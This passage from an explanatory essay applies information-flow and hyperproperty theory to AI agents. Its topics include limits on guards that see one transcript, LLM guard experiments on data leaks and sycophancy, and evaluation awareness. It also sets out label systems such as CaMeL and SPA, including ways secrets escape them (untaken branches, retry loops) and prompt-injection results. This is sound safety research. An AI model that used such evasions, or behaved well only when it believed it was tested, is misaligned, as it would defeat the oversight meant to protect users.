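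They calculate that the true rate is at most 3.7%, with 95% confidence. (The Rule of Three gives almost the same figure, 3/80 = 3.75%.) This is a rate per episode, which is an awkward measure for a leak that is a difference between episodes. If the 80 trials formed 40 pairs, the corresponding bound per pair would be 7.2%.

The researchers had first concluded that there was a leak, because the hidden reason seemed to have a statistically significant effect on the messages, and the effect persisted with different random seeds. When they read the messages, they found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear in a different phrasing. They withdrew the finding because the policy covers the slots, any reasons attached, the level of detail and the recipient, but not the wording.

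This was correct under their rule, but it shows how much depends on α. If an assistant's wording varied systematically with the hidden reason, a careful recipient could learn something about that reason, just as a visitor with a watch could learn the diagnosis from a board that showed only a tick. Somebody has to decide whether wording counts, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing D and α for a realistic workflow can take considerable judgement. Although the theorem holds for every choice of D and α, an audit's result holds only for the ones the auditor chose.

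The tasks were also synthetic, and nobody has yet measured how often agents break the purpose rule in real work with many tools. Pandey and colleagues attribute the clean result to the model's behaviour, since no guard compared its executions. A company that replaces the model would have to repeat the audit, because the new model may behave differently under the same guard.

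## What can be established when the same plan behaves differently each time?

Suppose an auditor gives the scheduling assistant two calendars that differ only in a hidden reason, and it offers different slots. The difference may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The coin-tossing robot's route also varies by chance, since it takes the detour on heads whatever the diagnosis. An officer who rejects any robot whose matched executions differ would reject this one, although its board reveals nothing about the diagnosis.

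She could instead ask only which times are possible with each diagnosis, but that test is too weak. Consider a two-coin robot. On tails, it follows the original rule and takes the detour only with infectious parcels. On heads, it tosses again and takes the detour if the second toss is heads too. If the lift works, parcels for ward 1 arrive with these probabilities:

| | Minute 4 | Minute 6 |
|---|---|---|
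| Ordinary diagnosis | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Infectious diagnosis | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Either time is possible with either diagnosis, so this robot satisfies generalized noninterference. But minute 6 is three times as likely with an infectious parcel as with an ordinary one, so a visitor who knows this and observes minute 6 gains evidence that the parcel is infectious.

The officer therefore has to compare probabilities. For any two world states that differ only in the diagnosis, the board must show any given time with the same probability in both, or nearly the same. The coin-tossing robot meets the strict version, but the two-coin robot does not. Computer scientists call such requirements probabilistic hyperproperties.

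### Differential privacy

One way to make "nearly the same" exact is to limit the ratio between the two probabilities. Differential privacy does this for a randomised algorithm A that answers queries about a database. A is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one entry and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 0, the two distributions must be equal. A larger ε allows them to differ more.

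If we treat the diagnosis as the one entry that differs, the largest ratio for the two-coin robot is (3/4) / (1/4) = 3, so the robot is ε-differentially private for ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose a visitor believes that one patient in ten is infectious, or odds of 1 to 9. After reading "minute 6", she should raise the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If a second parcel for the same patient also arrives at minute 6, with new coin tosses, the odds rise to 9 to 9, or 50%. Each further errand can multiply the odds by up to 3, so the protection weakens with repetition.

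In *HyperPCTL*, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) obtain the same ln 3 for a survey about an embarrassing or illegal activity. Each participant tosses a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads tosses again to decide between "yes" and "no". A "yes" proves nothing about the person who gave it, but a researcher who knows the procedure can still estimate how common the activity is. If 30% of participants have engaged in it, about 40% will say "yes" (0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 1/4), and the researcher can work back from 40% to 30%.

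Anyone who knows the procedure can calculate ε, but this is much harder for a tester who sees only outputs. Suppose an algorithm nearly always outputs 0, but once in a billion queries outputs a code that identifies the database. The code has a positive probability for that database and probability 0 for any other, so no ε satisfies the definition, yet a million queries would probably return only zeros. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that no finite number of queries to a black box can verify the guarantee. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this result to tests that only have to disprove the guarantee.

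A weaker guarantee allows privacy to fail with a small probability δ. Testing it takes at least about 1/δ² queries per database, according to Gilbert and McMillan. For δ = 10⁻⁸, which they give as a typical value, that is 10¹⁶ queries, or about 317 years at a million per second. They also prove that verifying a guarantee is at least as hard as breaking it. If r queries per database are enough to test a guarantee, they are also enough to tell some two neighbouring databases apart whenever an algorithm clearly violates it. A strong guarantee is meant to make this difficult, so a guarantee that is easy to test cannot be strong. They conclude that either the tester must accept a weak guarantee or the algorithm's owner must disclose more about the algorithm.

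### Proving requirements about probabilities

If the plan is available, a computer can do the comparison. The standard logics for random systems can state that the robot delivers with probability of at least 0.9, but they cannot compare the probabilities of independent executions. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic, HyperPCTL, adds this. The officer could write her requirement as

∀σ. ∀σ′. match(σ, σ′) → P(F six_σ) = P(F six_σ′),

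with a second formula of the same form for minute 4. Here σ and σ′ are starting states, "match" means that they agree on the ward and the lift, and P(F six_σ) is the probability that the board eventually shows minute 6 after a start in σ. For systems in which every step has a known probability, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give a checking algorithm based on self-composition. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system if the formula stays the same.

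Many systems also contain choices that nobody can assign a probability to, such as the order in which a scheduler runs two processes. No algorithm can check every HyperPCTL formula for such systems. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking is often fast if the formula only compares the probabilities of reaching certain states.

One example from Gerlach and colleagues is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased source of zeros and ones. The method draws two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. This is exactly fair if the bias never changes. But suppose the probability of a 0 can vary between 0.59 and 0.61. If it is always 0.61 for the first bit of each pair and 0.59 for the second, the method returns 0 about 52% of the time. Using their program, Gerlach and colleagues found that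 the probabilities of returning 0 and 1 are not always equal, but never differ by more than 0.1.

### The most that one transcript can reveal

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, derives a limit on guards that see one execution by bounding the difference between probabilities instead of their ratio. It also measures how close language models come to this limit.

Suppose a company's assistant serves many customers from one system, and a fault can make it answer one customer with another's data. A guard reads one transcript, in which a customer asks for her delivery address and the assistant states one. The guard must approve or block the transcript. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts when the system works properly, and let P₁ be their distribution when it leaks. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they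 assign to the same event:

TV(P₀, P₁) = max over all events E of |P₀(E) − P₁(E)|.

This is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if no transcript can come from both. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the formula used for the clinic's lottery.

For example, suppose the working system outputs one of four addresses, each with probability 1/4. The leaking system outputs each of those addresses, and each of four blood groups, with probability 1/8. The two systems' probabilities differ by 1/8 for each of the eight values, so the distance is ½ · 8 · 1/8 = ½.

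A guard's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean transcripts it approves. A guard that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%. If A is the set of transcripts that the guard approves, its balanced accuracy is

½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

The last step holds because "the transcript is in A" is an event, and TV is the largest difference in probability between the two distributions for any event. A randomized guard does no better, since its score is an average of the scores of deterministic guards. In the example, the bound is 75%, which a guard reaches by blocking every blood group. This stops half of the leaks and blocks no clean transcripts.

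Xu acknowledges that the inequality is a classical result; the preprint's contribution is to use it as a benchmark for guards. The theorem of Pandey and colleagues applies to guards that never raise a false alarm on any compliant system, whereas Xu's bound allows false alarms but covers only one particular pair of distributions. If a system's leaks tend to look odd, a guard with one transcript may catch many of them, even though no transcript proves a leak.

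### Nine models against the bound

To use the yardstick, Xu needed transcripts whose total variation distance was known exactly. The experiments cover 40 kinds of personal data, each with a list of four interchangeable values. For each trial, a program draws two different values from a list and randomly assigns one to the customer and the other to somebody else. A clean transcript states the customer's value, and a leak states the other person's. Both are equally likely to be any value on the list, so the distance between clean and leaking transcripts is 0 and no guard can tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy.

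Xu then made some leaks conspicuous by taking the leaked value from the wrong list with probability λ, as in a delivery address of "O+". The distance is then exactly λ. At λ = 1, every leaked value comes from the wrong list, and a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the right list scores 100%.

Nine language models acted as guards. At λ = 0 they scored about 50%, the best possible result at that setting. At λ = 1 they averaged only 60.9%, and the best model reached 70%. Some of the more advanced models were among the worst because they gave nearly every transcript the same verdict. Xu found no relation between a model's capability and its shortfall, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

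Xu added one sentence telling seven of the models to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested field, and their average at λ = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At λ = 0 their average stayed at chance, going from 50.3% to 49.2%, as the bound requires.

Most of the shortfall therefore came from models that could recognise a wrong kind of value but did not use it as a reason to block. The original instructions asked only whether the session was "safe to release", and mentioned isolation and privacy. A model could reasonably regard "O+" as a silly mistake rather than somebody else's data, so part of the shortfall may come from an unclear question. Xu does not explain the remaining 16.2 points.

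The bound also assumes that the guard knows both distributions. In a control experiment, the distance was again 1, but the clue to a leak was which value from the correct list the assistant stated. Only somebody who knew how Xu's program chose values could have used this clue. The models scored 49.8%, and the 20-line program scored 50%. A guard can therefore fall short of the bound because it lacks knowledge, and telling it to check carefully would not supply that knowledge.

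### Imagining a second execution and running one

In another experiment, Xu returned to leaks that one transcript cannot reveal and varied what the guards received. Some guards saw a second execution of the same request, run after Xu changed the other customer's data. Others received the customer's true value from the company's records. Xu also gave some guards an explicit rule to compare the two values and block if they differ. Guards with only one transcript had to imagine a second execution and apply the rule to it. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

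| What the guard has | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagined second execution) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The models did worse than random guessing when they imagined the second execution. The imagined value matched the real one in 1.2% of cases, while picking at random from a list of four would have matched in 25%. The models usually repeated the value they had just read, and when they did, they followed the rule and approved the transcript 97% of the time. When they imagined a different value, the rule told them to block, but they did so only 15% of the time. There was some reason to distrust a difference the models had made up, but when Xu offered "cannot verify" as an answer, they chose it in only 12.6% of these undecidable cases. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B,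 approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean transcripts.

The second execution helped the guards much more when they also had the rule. Without the rule, they often failed to use the difference between the two executions. The nine newer models that judged the scheduling assistant seemed better at using such differences, but they had a different task, and their joint test included no harmless pairs.

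Xu repeated the experiment on three other kinds of material:

- **Sycophancy.** A sycophantic model agrees with whatever opinion the user states. Xu kept only transcripts in which the answer matched the user's opinion, so an honest model and a sycophantic one looked the same. Guards with one transcript scored 49.6%. With a second execution in which the user stated the opposite opinion, and a rule for comparing the two, they averaged 83.9%. But GPT-4o-mini stayed at 50%, although it had done very well on leaks between customers.
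- **Longer sessions.** Guards with one transcript stayed at chance whether the session had 2 turns or 64. With two executions and the rule, two of the seven models got much worse as sessions grew longer, losing up to 39 points, while the other five held steady or improved.
- **Real server code.** Xu exploited a known flaw in the cache of a production server for language models, which could return one customer's data to another. Guards with two executions and the rule scored 92.6%.

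A company that tests such a guard on short conversations cannot assume the result holds for long ones or for a different requirement.

### How many runs a small difference takes

So far, the assistant's answer has changed between executions only if there was a leak. If it also varies by chance, two executions may not be enough to show a leak. Suppose the scheduling assistant offers slot 10 in 50% of executions if the busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and in 60% if it contains the confidential interview. The total variation distance between the two distributions of offers is then 0.1. Any finite series of offers could have come from either calendar, so no number of executions can prove with certainty that the distributions differ. The requirement that they be equal is therefore not a k-safety property for any k.

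The auditor can still gather statistical evidence. If she runs each calendar k times, chance typically shifts the difference between the two observed frequencies by about 0.7/√k. To detect a true difference of size e, she needs this error to be clearly smaller than e, so k must grow in proportion to 1/e². Xu proves that a number of runs on the order of 1/e² is both necessary and sufficient. The constant factor matters in practice. For e = 0.1, 1/e² is 100, but with 100 runs per calendar the typical error is 7 percentage points, which can easily hide a difference of 10. With 400 runs, the error is 3.5 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take a hundred times as many runs as detecting one of 10.

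These figures assume an answer with two possible values. If the auditor compares whole messages, there may be a million possible messages, and she does not know how often each should occur. The general formula that Xu cites then gives on the order of 200,000 runs for a difference of 0.1, again up to a constant.

The auditor needs far fewer runs when comparing something that hardly varies by chance. In one of Xu's experiments, the assistant reworded its answer every time, but the guards compared only the value it stated. A leaking assistant stated a value drawn at random from a list of four in each run. It escaped detection only if all k runs produced the same value, which has a probability of 1/4 for two runs and 1/64 for four. The best expected scores are therefore 87.5% and 99.2%, and the guards scored 88.4% and 99.3%.

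### What to compare

Comparing only the stated value makes the test practical, but a leak can also appear elsewhere in the answer. Xu tested this with answers that mentioned a second piece of personal data in passing. Some guards compared only the value the customer had asked for, and others had to block if anything differed.

| What the guard compares | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught elsewhere | Clean transcripts blocked |
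|---|---|---|---|
| The requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The narrow comparison misses 98.6% of leaks outside the requested value. The broad one catches most of them but also blocks three quarters of the clean transcripts, because it counts harmless rewording as a difference. Strictly following the instruction to block any difference would have blocked every clean transcript, but some models let transcripts through when only the wording had changed. GPT-4o did this most, so it blocked only 6% of clean transcripts, but it also caught only 40% of the leaks outside the requested value.

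Xu derives a formula for the best compromise. Suppose an answer has m parts, each equally likely to contain the leak, and each part changes harmlessly in a share q of repeated runs, independently of the others. A guard that compares s parts, and blocks if any of them differs, has a balanced accuracy of

½[1 + (s/m) · (1 − q)ˢ].

Here s/m is the chance that the guard compares the part that leaks, and (1 − q)ˢ is the chance that none of the parts it compares has changed harmlessly. With ten parts and q = 0.2, the guard scores 54.0% if it compares one part, 58.2% if it compares five, and 55.4% if it compares all ten. With a hundred parts, even the best choice of s gives only 50.8%.

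Choosing different parts therefore helps little, and the guard has to reduce q, which it can do by comparing what the parts mean instead of how they are worded. If harmless changes never counted as differences, a guard could compare all ten parts and score 100%. The problem returns if the wording itself carries information, as it could in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A flaw that two AI judges missed

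Xu wrote the first version of the benchmark by hand, with one pair of values for each kind of data. In 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a guard could beat 50% just by blocking large numbers and late dates. A bias this strong would arise by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Two language models had examined all 40 pairs and wrongly certified that nobody could tell from one transcript whether the value was the customer's own.

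After Xu replaced the handwritten pairs with random draws, three of the original findings turned out to be wrong. For example, models that knew the customer's true value but had no comparison rule had seemed to score 90%, but they scored 68.2% on the random pairs because they had relied partly on the size of the values. A fourth claim, that capability had nothing to do with the gap, also proved wrong when the extra sentence about checking the kind of value closed most of the gap.

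Xu recommends proving by construction that a transcript contains no clue, as the coin toss between the two values does, instead of asking language models to judge. That proof covers the benchmark's artificial transcripts but doesn't show how conspicuous leaks are in real services, which determines how useful a guard that sees only one transcript would be there.

The models, which include GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might well notice that "O+" is not an address without being told to check, so the 60.9% is weak evidence about current guards. The bound does not depend on the model, so if the distance is 0, a more capable guard with one transcript will still score 50%.

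### Behaving the same in tests and in real use

Running a system again helps only if the extra run is representative, and Xu concedes that a system that recognises a probe can behave well only during the probe. The requirement that a model behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested is itself a requirement on pairs of executions that share a task but differ in that belief. One transcript cannot show what the model would have done under the other belief. Because the model's answers vary by chance, checking the requirement means comparing the distribution of answers under one belief with the distribution under the other.

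Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, made such a comparison with 35 open-weight models. They gave the models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The last two averages differ by only one percentage point, but individual models may have shifted in opposite directions, and a model might not believe what it is told.

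The difficulty also makes improvements between models harder to interpret. In simulated security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, newer Anthropic models misbehaved less than an earlier one, but they also recognised more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

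## Can a plan be built so that the requirement holds from the start?

The hospital could satisfy requirement B (the time on the board does not depend on the diagnosis) by leaving the diagnosis off the robot's orders, since the robot cannot reveal a diagnosis it never receives. The robot would then have to treat all parcels alike, as it does in the direct plan and the detour plan. But if only infectious parcels are to take the detour, the robot needs the diagnosis to choose its route, and the plan has to keep the diagnosis from affecting the time on the board.

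### One copy of the program for each level of secrecy

In 2010 Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced secure multi-execution, which separates these two uses of a secret. A computer runs the program once for each level of secrecy and controls what each copy can read and write. The robot needs two copies:

1. The public copy receives the real ward and the real state of the lift, but a dummy diagnosis, say "ordinary".
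2. The secret copy receives all the real inputs.
3. Only the public copy writes to the board. The computer discards its commands to the motors.
4. Only the secret copy drives the robot. The computer discards what it would have written on the board.

The public copy reads nothing that depends on the diagnosis, so what it writes can't depend on the diagnosis. This argument works for any program, even an unexamined one. Because the robot's real position depends on the diagnosis, the public copy must not read it and has to calculate the arrival time from the plan. The public copy also runs first, so that a secret copy that never finishes can't hold up the board.

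Suppose the robot carries an infectious parcel to ward 1 under the original plan. The secret copy takes the detour and arrives at minute 6, but the public copy calculates the time for an ordinary parcel, so the board shows minute 4. The hospital has kept the diagnosis secret by publishing a false arrival time. The table compares this with the earlier repair, in which the robot waits 2 minutes when it carries an ordinary parcel.

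| Plan for ward 1, lift working | Ordinary parcel arrives | Infectious parcel arrives | Board shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | minute 4 | minute 6 | the true time |
| Two copies, dummy diagnosis "ordinary" | minute 4 | minute 6 | always minute 4 |
| Waiting with ordinary parcels | minute 6 | minute 6 | always minute 6 |

Waiting keeps the board accurate but slows ordinary deliveries. The mean delivery time over both wards rises from 5.5 to 6.5 minutes, above the 6 minutes the hospital wanted to allow. With two copies, deliveries stay fast, but staff who rely on the board will look for infectious parcels 2 minutes too early. A visitor standing in the ward at minute 4 can also see that the parcel on the board hasn't arrived, and infer the diagnosis.

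The two copies protect the diagnosis better when something unexpected happens, though. The crowded corridor would make the waiting robot reveal the diagnosis, but the public copy never takes the detour, so it still shows minute 4.

Secure multi-execution also preserves what each observer sees if a program already leaks no secrets, although outputs to different observers may appear in a different order. The direct plan would still put minutes 4 and 5 on the board, and the detour plan would still put minutes 6 and 7. Because secure multi-execution runs a second execution, it can stop leaks without false alarms, which a guard that monitors only one execution cannot do.

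The scheduling assistant could work the same way. One copy would receive the free and busy slots with dummy reasons, and only this copy would write to colleagues. Its offers could not depend on the real reasons, so nobody would have to compare executions. This would require an extra run of the language model for each request.

### Labels on data

Most systems that build secrecy into AI agents run the agent once and attach labels to its data, a method called information-flow control. A label records how secret the data are and how far the agent may trust them. With two levels of each, the rule for combining labels that Girrens and Wang (2026) use in *SPA* becomes

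(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂)),

where c is secrecy and i is trust. The result is as secret as the most secret ingredient and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one. If an agent writes a letter using a patient's record (secret, trusted) and a web page (public, untrusted), the letter is secret and untrusted.

Each tool has a policy that sets the highest secrecy level and the lowest trust level of the data it may receive. A tool that emails outsiders accepts only public data, so the system blocks the letter. A tool for bank transfers requires trusted data, so the system blocks a payment to an account number from a web page, even if the number is correct. Summarising a text with a language model does not lift these restrictions, because the summary inherits the labels of everything the model read.

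Fides and CaMeL, two of the guards that Pandey and colleagues rated, apply such labels differently. Fides keeps one label for everything the planning model has read, and checks each tool call against this label and the labels of the call's arguments. It can also withhold a text from the model so that the text does not affect the label. CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program and never receives the tools' output. A quarantined model reads untrusted texts but cannot call tools. CaMeL runs the program and checks where each value came from and who may receive it.

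### Secrets that decide what happens next

A secret can also leak by determining which branch of a program runs. Suppose an agent tells a visitor "2 to 4" if the patient is infectious and "2 to 6" otherwise. Neither message contains anything copied from the patient's record, so a system that tracks only copied data allows both. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that Fides deliberately does not track this flow for secrets.

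CaMeL does track it. If a condition depends on a secret, CaMeL treats everything in the branch that runs as secret too, and blocks an email sent from there. However, Garby and colleagues show that a program can still leak through the branch that does not run. Their example reveals whether a bank balance is high. A hospital version has four lines:

1. calm := yes, send := yes
2. if the diagnosis is infectious, then calm := no
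3. if calm = yes, then send := no
4. if send = yes, then email the visitor

| After line | Infectious diagnosis | Ordinary diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm = yes, send = yes (both public) | calm = yes, send = yes (both public) |
| 2 | calm = no (secret) | calm = yes (public) |
| 3 | send = yes (public) | send = no (public) |
| 4 | the visitor gets an email | no email |

The visitor gets an email exactly when the patient is infectious, although "send" is labelled public in both executions. If the patient is infectious, the diagnosis prevents line 3 from changing "send". CaMeL updates a label only when an instruction runs, and the instruction that would change "send" runs only in the other execution.

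CaMeL also retries failed attempts in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. One blocked attempt reveals at most one bit, the answer to a yes/no question, but ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and a program that keeps retrying with different questions can extract the whole secret.

### A theorem for every program in a language

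Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, to close these gaps. A running LLMbda program can change only its conversation with the model. The program may not add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, and the interpreter stops it if it tries. This prevents the four-line trick, but the program stops for only one value of the secret, so whether it stops can still reveal one bit.

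The theorem allows for this. It states that for every level m and every label pc,

C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ ⇒ ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

- C is the conversation so far, e is the program with its data, and pc is the label of the decisions that led to this point.
- ∼ₘ means that the two look the same to an observer who may see only what is labelled m or lower.
- The double brackets stand for the probability of each result, as this observer sees it. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never produce a result.
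- μ ⌣ ν means that some list of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result.

If both programs always finish, the last condition forces the two sets of probabilities to be equal, which is the strict version of noninterference for random systems. If they don't always finish, the condition can hold even when an answer reveals the secret. Suppose a program tosses a public coin. On heads, it runs forever if the patient is infectious and otherwise answers "heads". On tails, it runs forever if the patient is ordinary and otherwise answers "tails". The program then answers "tails" half the time for an infectious patient and "heads" half the time for an ordinary one, and the rest of the time it gives no answer. With ω = ½ for each answer, the condition holds, yet anyone who receives an answer knows the diagnosis.

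Garby and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between what an observer sees in the two cases is at most the average probability of not finishing. In this example, the distance and the probability are both 50%. The guarantee is therefore strong only for agents that nearly always finish.

The theorem covers all programs in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent works. The Lean proof assistant has checked it, and the proofs are about the same interpreter that calls the model. But the developer still has to label the data correctly and put the right checks in front of the tools.

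The rules also block harmless behaviour. If the scheduling assistant puts the secret reasons into its conversation, every later answer there is labelled secret, and the assistant can't send its colleagues an offer even if the reasons had no influence on it. Labels can enforce a relational requirement from within one execution because the rules allow false alarms like this one. The developer could avoid it by having the model choose the slot in a separate conversation that contains only the free and busy times.

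### Fixing the plan before reading anything

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. A language model writes the plan once for each request, in a small language with six kinds of step, and never receives the tools' output. A separate program then works out the labels for every step and rejects the plan if any tool would receive data that its policy forbids.

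This check covers both branches of every condition. It treats each branch as at least as secret as the data in the condition, and no more trustworthy than that data. The four-line trick cannot be written in SPA's language, because a plan cannot change a variable once it has a value, and variables created inside a branch do not exist outside it. The check happens before the tools return any data, so a rejection cannot reveal what the data would have been.

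SPA keeps the labels on results it stores for later. Suppose an attacker puts a false account number on an invoice that the agent reads on Monday. If the user asks the agent on Tuesday to pay the invoice, the number is still labeled untrusted, and SPA rejects the payment.

| System | Secret copied into a message | Secret decides which branch runs | Branch that does not run | Other ways left open |
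|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | blocked | not tracked | not tracked | an optional exception for values with few possibilities |
| CaMeL | blocked | blocked | missed | the untracked retry loop |
| LLMbda | blocked | blocked | blocked | whether the program finishes, and data that it declares trusted |
| SPA | rejected in advance | rejected in advance | the plan language rules it out | misleading tool descriptions, unless SPA hides them from the planner |

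### What the labels cost

Researchers test agents on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Label checks sharply reduced the number of these tasks that agents completed.

| System and tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
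| SPA, AgentDojo tasks spread over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

In return, SPA reduced the success rate of the tested attacks to zero on single requests and to 0.2% on series of requests. The loss arises mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as the amount on an invoice it has to pay.

LLMbda has an instruction called "endorse", which declares untrusted data trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that it cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but it does give attackers a way to influence the agent. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

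Randori's advantage over CaMeL is hard to interpret because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori's attack figures are also due in large part to its structure. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that a plan written in advance would never contain, so labels were hardly needed.

Another way to reduce the loss is to help an agent continue after a blocked call, as *APPA* does (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026). It can ask for approval of one particular call or remove the sensitive parts of a text. It can also start a temporary copy of the agent to read an untrusted page. The copy returns only an answer from a fixed list, and the original agent's label does not change.

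An attacker can still make the copy choose a false answer from the list. With four possible answers, the attacker can control up to two bits per reply. Kravchenko and colleagues state that their guarantee is not general noninterference, because policies may authorise the release of restricted data. They observed no successful attack in tests of 1,320 guarded episodes, and their agents achieved 64.2% to 91% utility.

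### Labels that spread between agents

When several agents work together, a secrecy label can spread from one to the next. Suppose one agent reads a patient's record and sends its result to a second agent through a third. The third agent only passes the message on, but if it keeps the message in memory, all its later work is labelled secret too.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and distributed the calls among five agents. Some calls introduced a secret label, and an agent that received one kept it. They measured lost utility as the share of calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one.

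Across nine ways of connecting the agents, the density of connections had a rank correlation of up to −0.96 with lost utility. Groups with more direct connections lost less because fewer messages passed through agents that did not need them. With four secret calls, connecting all agents through a central one lost about 5 percentage points more utility than an ideal layout, and a ring lost about 3 points more.

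More connections also mean more channels to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 connections, and 20 such agents have 190. Adding agents reduced the loss, and so did giving the secret tool calls to a few specialised agents. But some loss remained even in the ideal layout, where every message went straight to the agent that needed it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot solve the problem and that systems also need ways to declassify data.

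The simulation involved no language model and no real work. It also counted every call under a secret label as lost, although real policies would permit many of them. The correlation is based on only nine layouts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its strength.

### Searching for a plan that keeps its destination secret

Information-flow control restricts a plan that somebody else supplies. A computer can also search for a plan that meets the requirement, as in Wang and colleagues' work on robots on grids. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties for Signal Temporal Logics* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to robots that move through continuous space with limited speed and steering. Its requirements are in HyperSTL, a relative of HyperLTL that can compare positions and other measured quantities across executions.

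Suppose the requirement is that there is a path π₁ such that every other possible path π₂ stands in a certain relation to it. The computer cannot try infinitely many paths π₂, so it collects the troublesome ones:

1. It finds a π₁ that satisfies the requirement together with one example of π₂.
2. It keeps π₁ fixed and searches for a π₂ that violates the requirement.
3. If it finds none, π₁ is the solution. Otherwise, it adds this π₂ to its list.
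4. It looks for a new π₁ that works with every π₂ on the list, and returns to step 2. If no such π₁ exists, the task is impossible.

Zhao and colleagues prove that any plan the method returns satisfies the requirement. They extend the method to formulas that switch between "there is" and "for all" any number of times, and tested it on three simulated tasks. In each, a wheeled robot had to visit two warehouses and then one of several destinations:

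- **Hiding a visit.** One of three destinations was secret. Four time steps before the robot reached it, an observer still could not rule out that the robot was going elsewhere.
- **Hiding among alternatives.** There were four destinations, and at least three had to remain plausible until shortly before the robot arrived.
- **Being predictable.** A drone had to be able to tell two time steps in advance that the robot would reach a certain destination, so that it could prepare to help.

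Only the last task needs the list of troublesome paths, because its requirement covers every path that completes the task. To hide a destination, the computer just has to find enough alternative paths.

In the tasks with an observer, the observer knows how the robot moves and what its task is, but not which plan it follows. The comparison is therefore between all paths the robot could take, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. An observer who obtained the list of steering commands would know the destination, and someone with the same software and settings might be able to recalculate it.

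The guarantee also depends on step 2, because if the search overlooks a violating path, the computer accepts a plan that fails. When the robot can choose among infinitely many speeds and steering angles, the loop may never end, so Zhao and colleagues have to limit the number of rounds. They report no running times, and their robot follows its commands exactly, without wind, slipping wheels or other disturbances.

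### Learning a plan by trial and error

A search of this kind requires a model of how the world responds to each action, but reinforcement learning does not. Agents try actions, receive a reward, and gradually choose actions that bring more reward. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) derives the reward from a HyperLTL formula in three stages.

The method first removes "there is" from the formula. If every path of one agent must have a matching path of another, it replaces the second path with a function that calculates it from the first. It then turns the formula into a score for how close a set of paths comes to satisfying it. The score for "robot 1 is at its goal" is 1 minus the robot's distance from the goal. The score for "A and B" is the lower of their two scores. The score for "always A" is the lowest score A has at any moment, and the score for "eventually A" is the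 highest. A standard learning algorithm then uses the formula's score as its reward.

In one test, a firefighter had to put out a fire on a grid of nine squares, while a medic had to rescue two victims without entering a burning square or moving too far from the firefighter. After 5,000 training episodes, the agents needed about 144 steps on average to rescue both victims, compared with 787 for agents trained with a hand-designed reward, though 144 steps is still a lot for such a small grid. The method also beat the hand-designed rewards at collecting treasure and at a domino puzzle.

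In another test, two robots had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with a shield, which blocks unsafe moves. The table shows averages after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, HypRL | Steps, shield | Collisions, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
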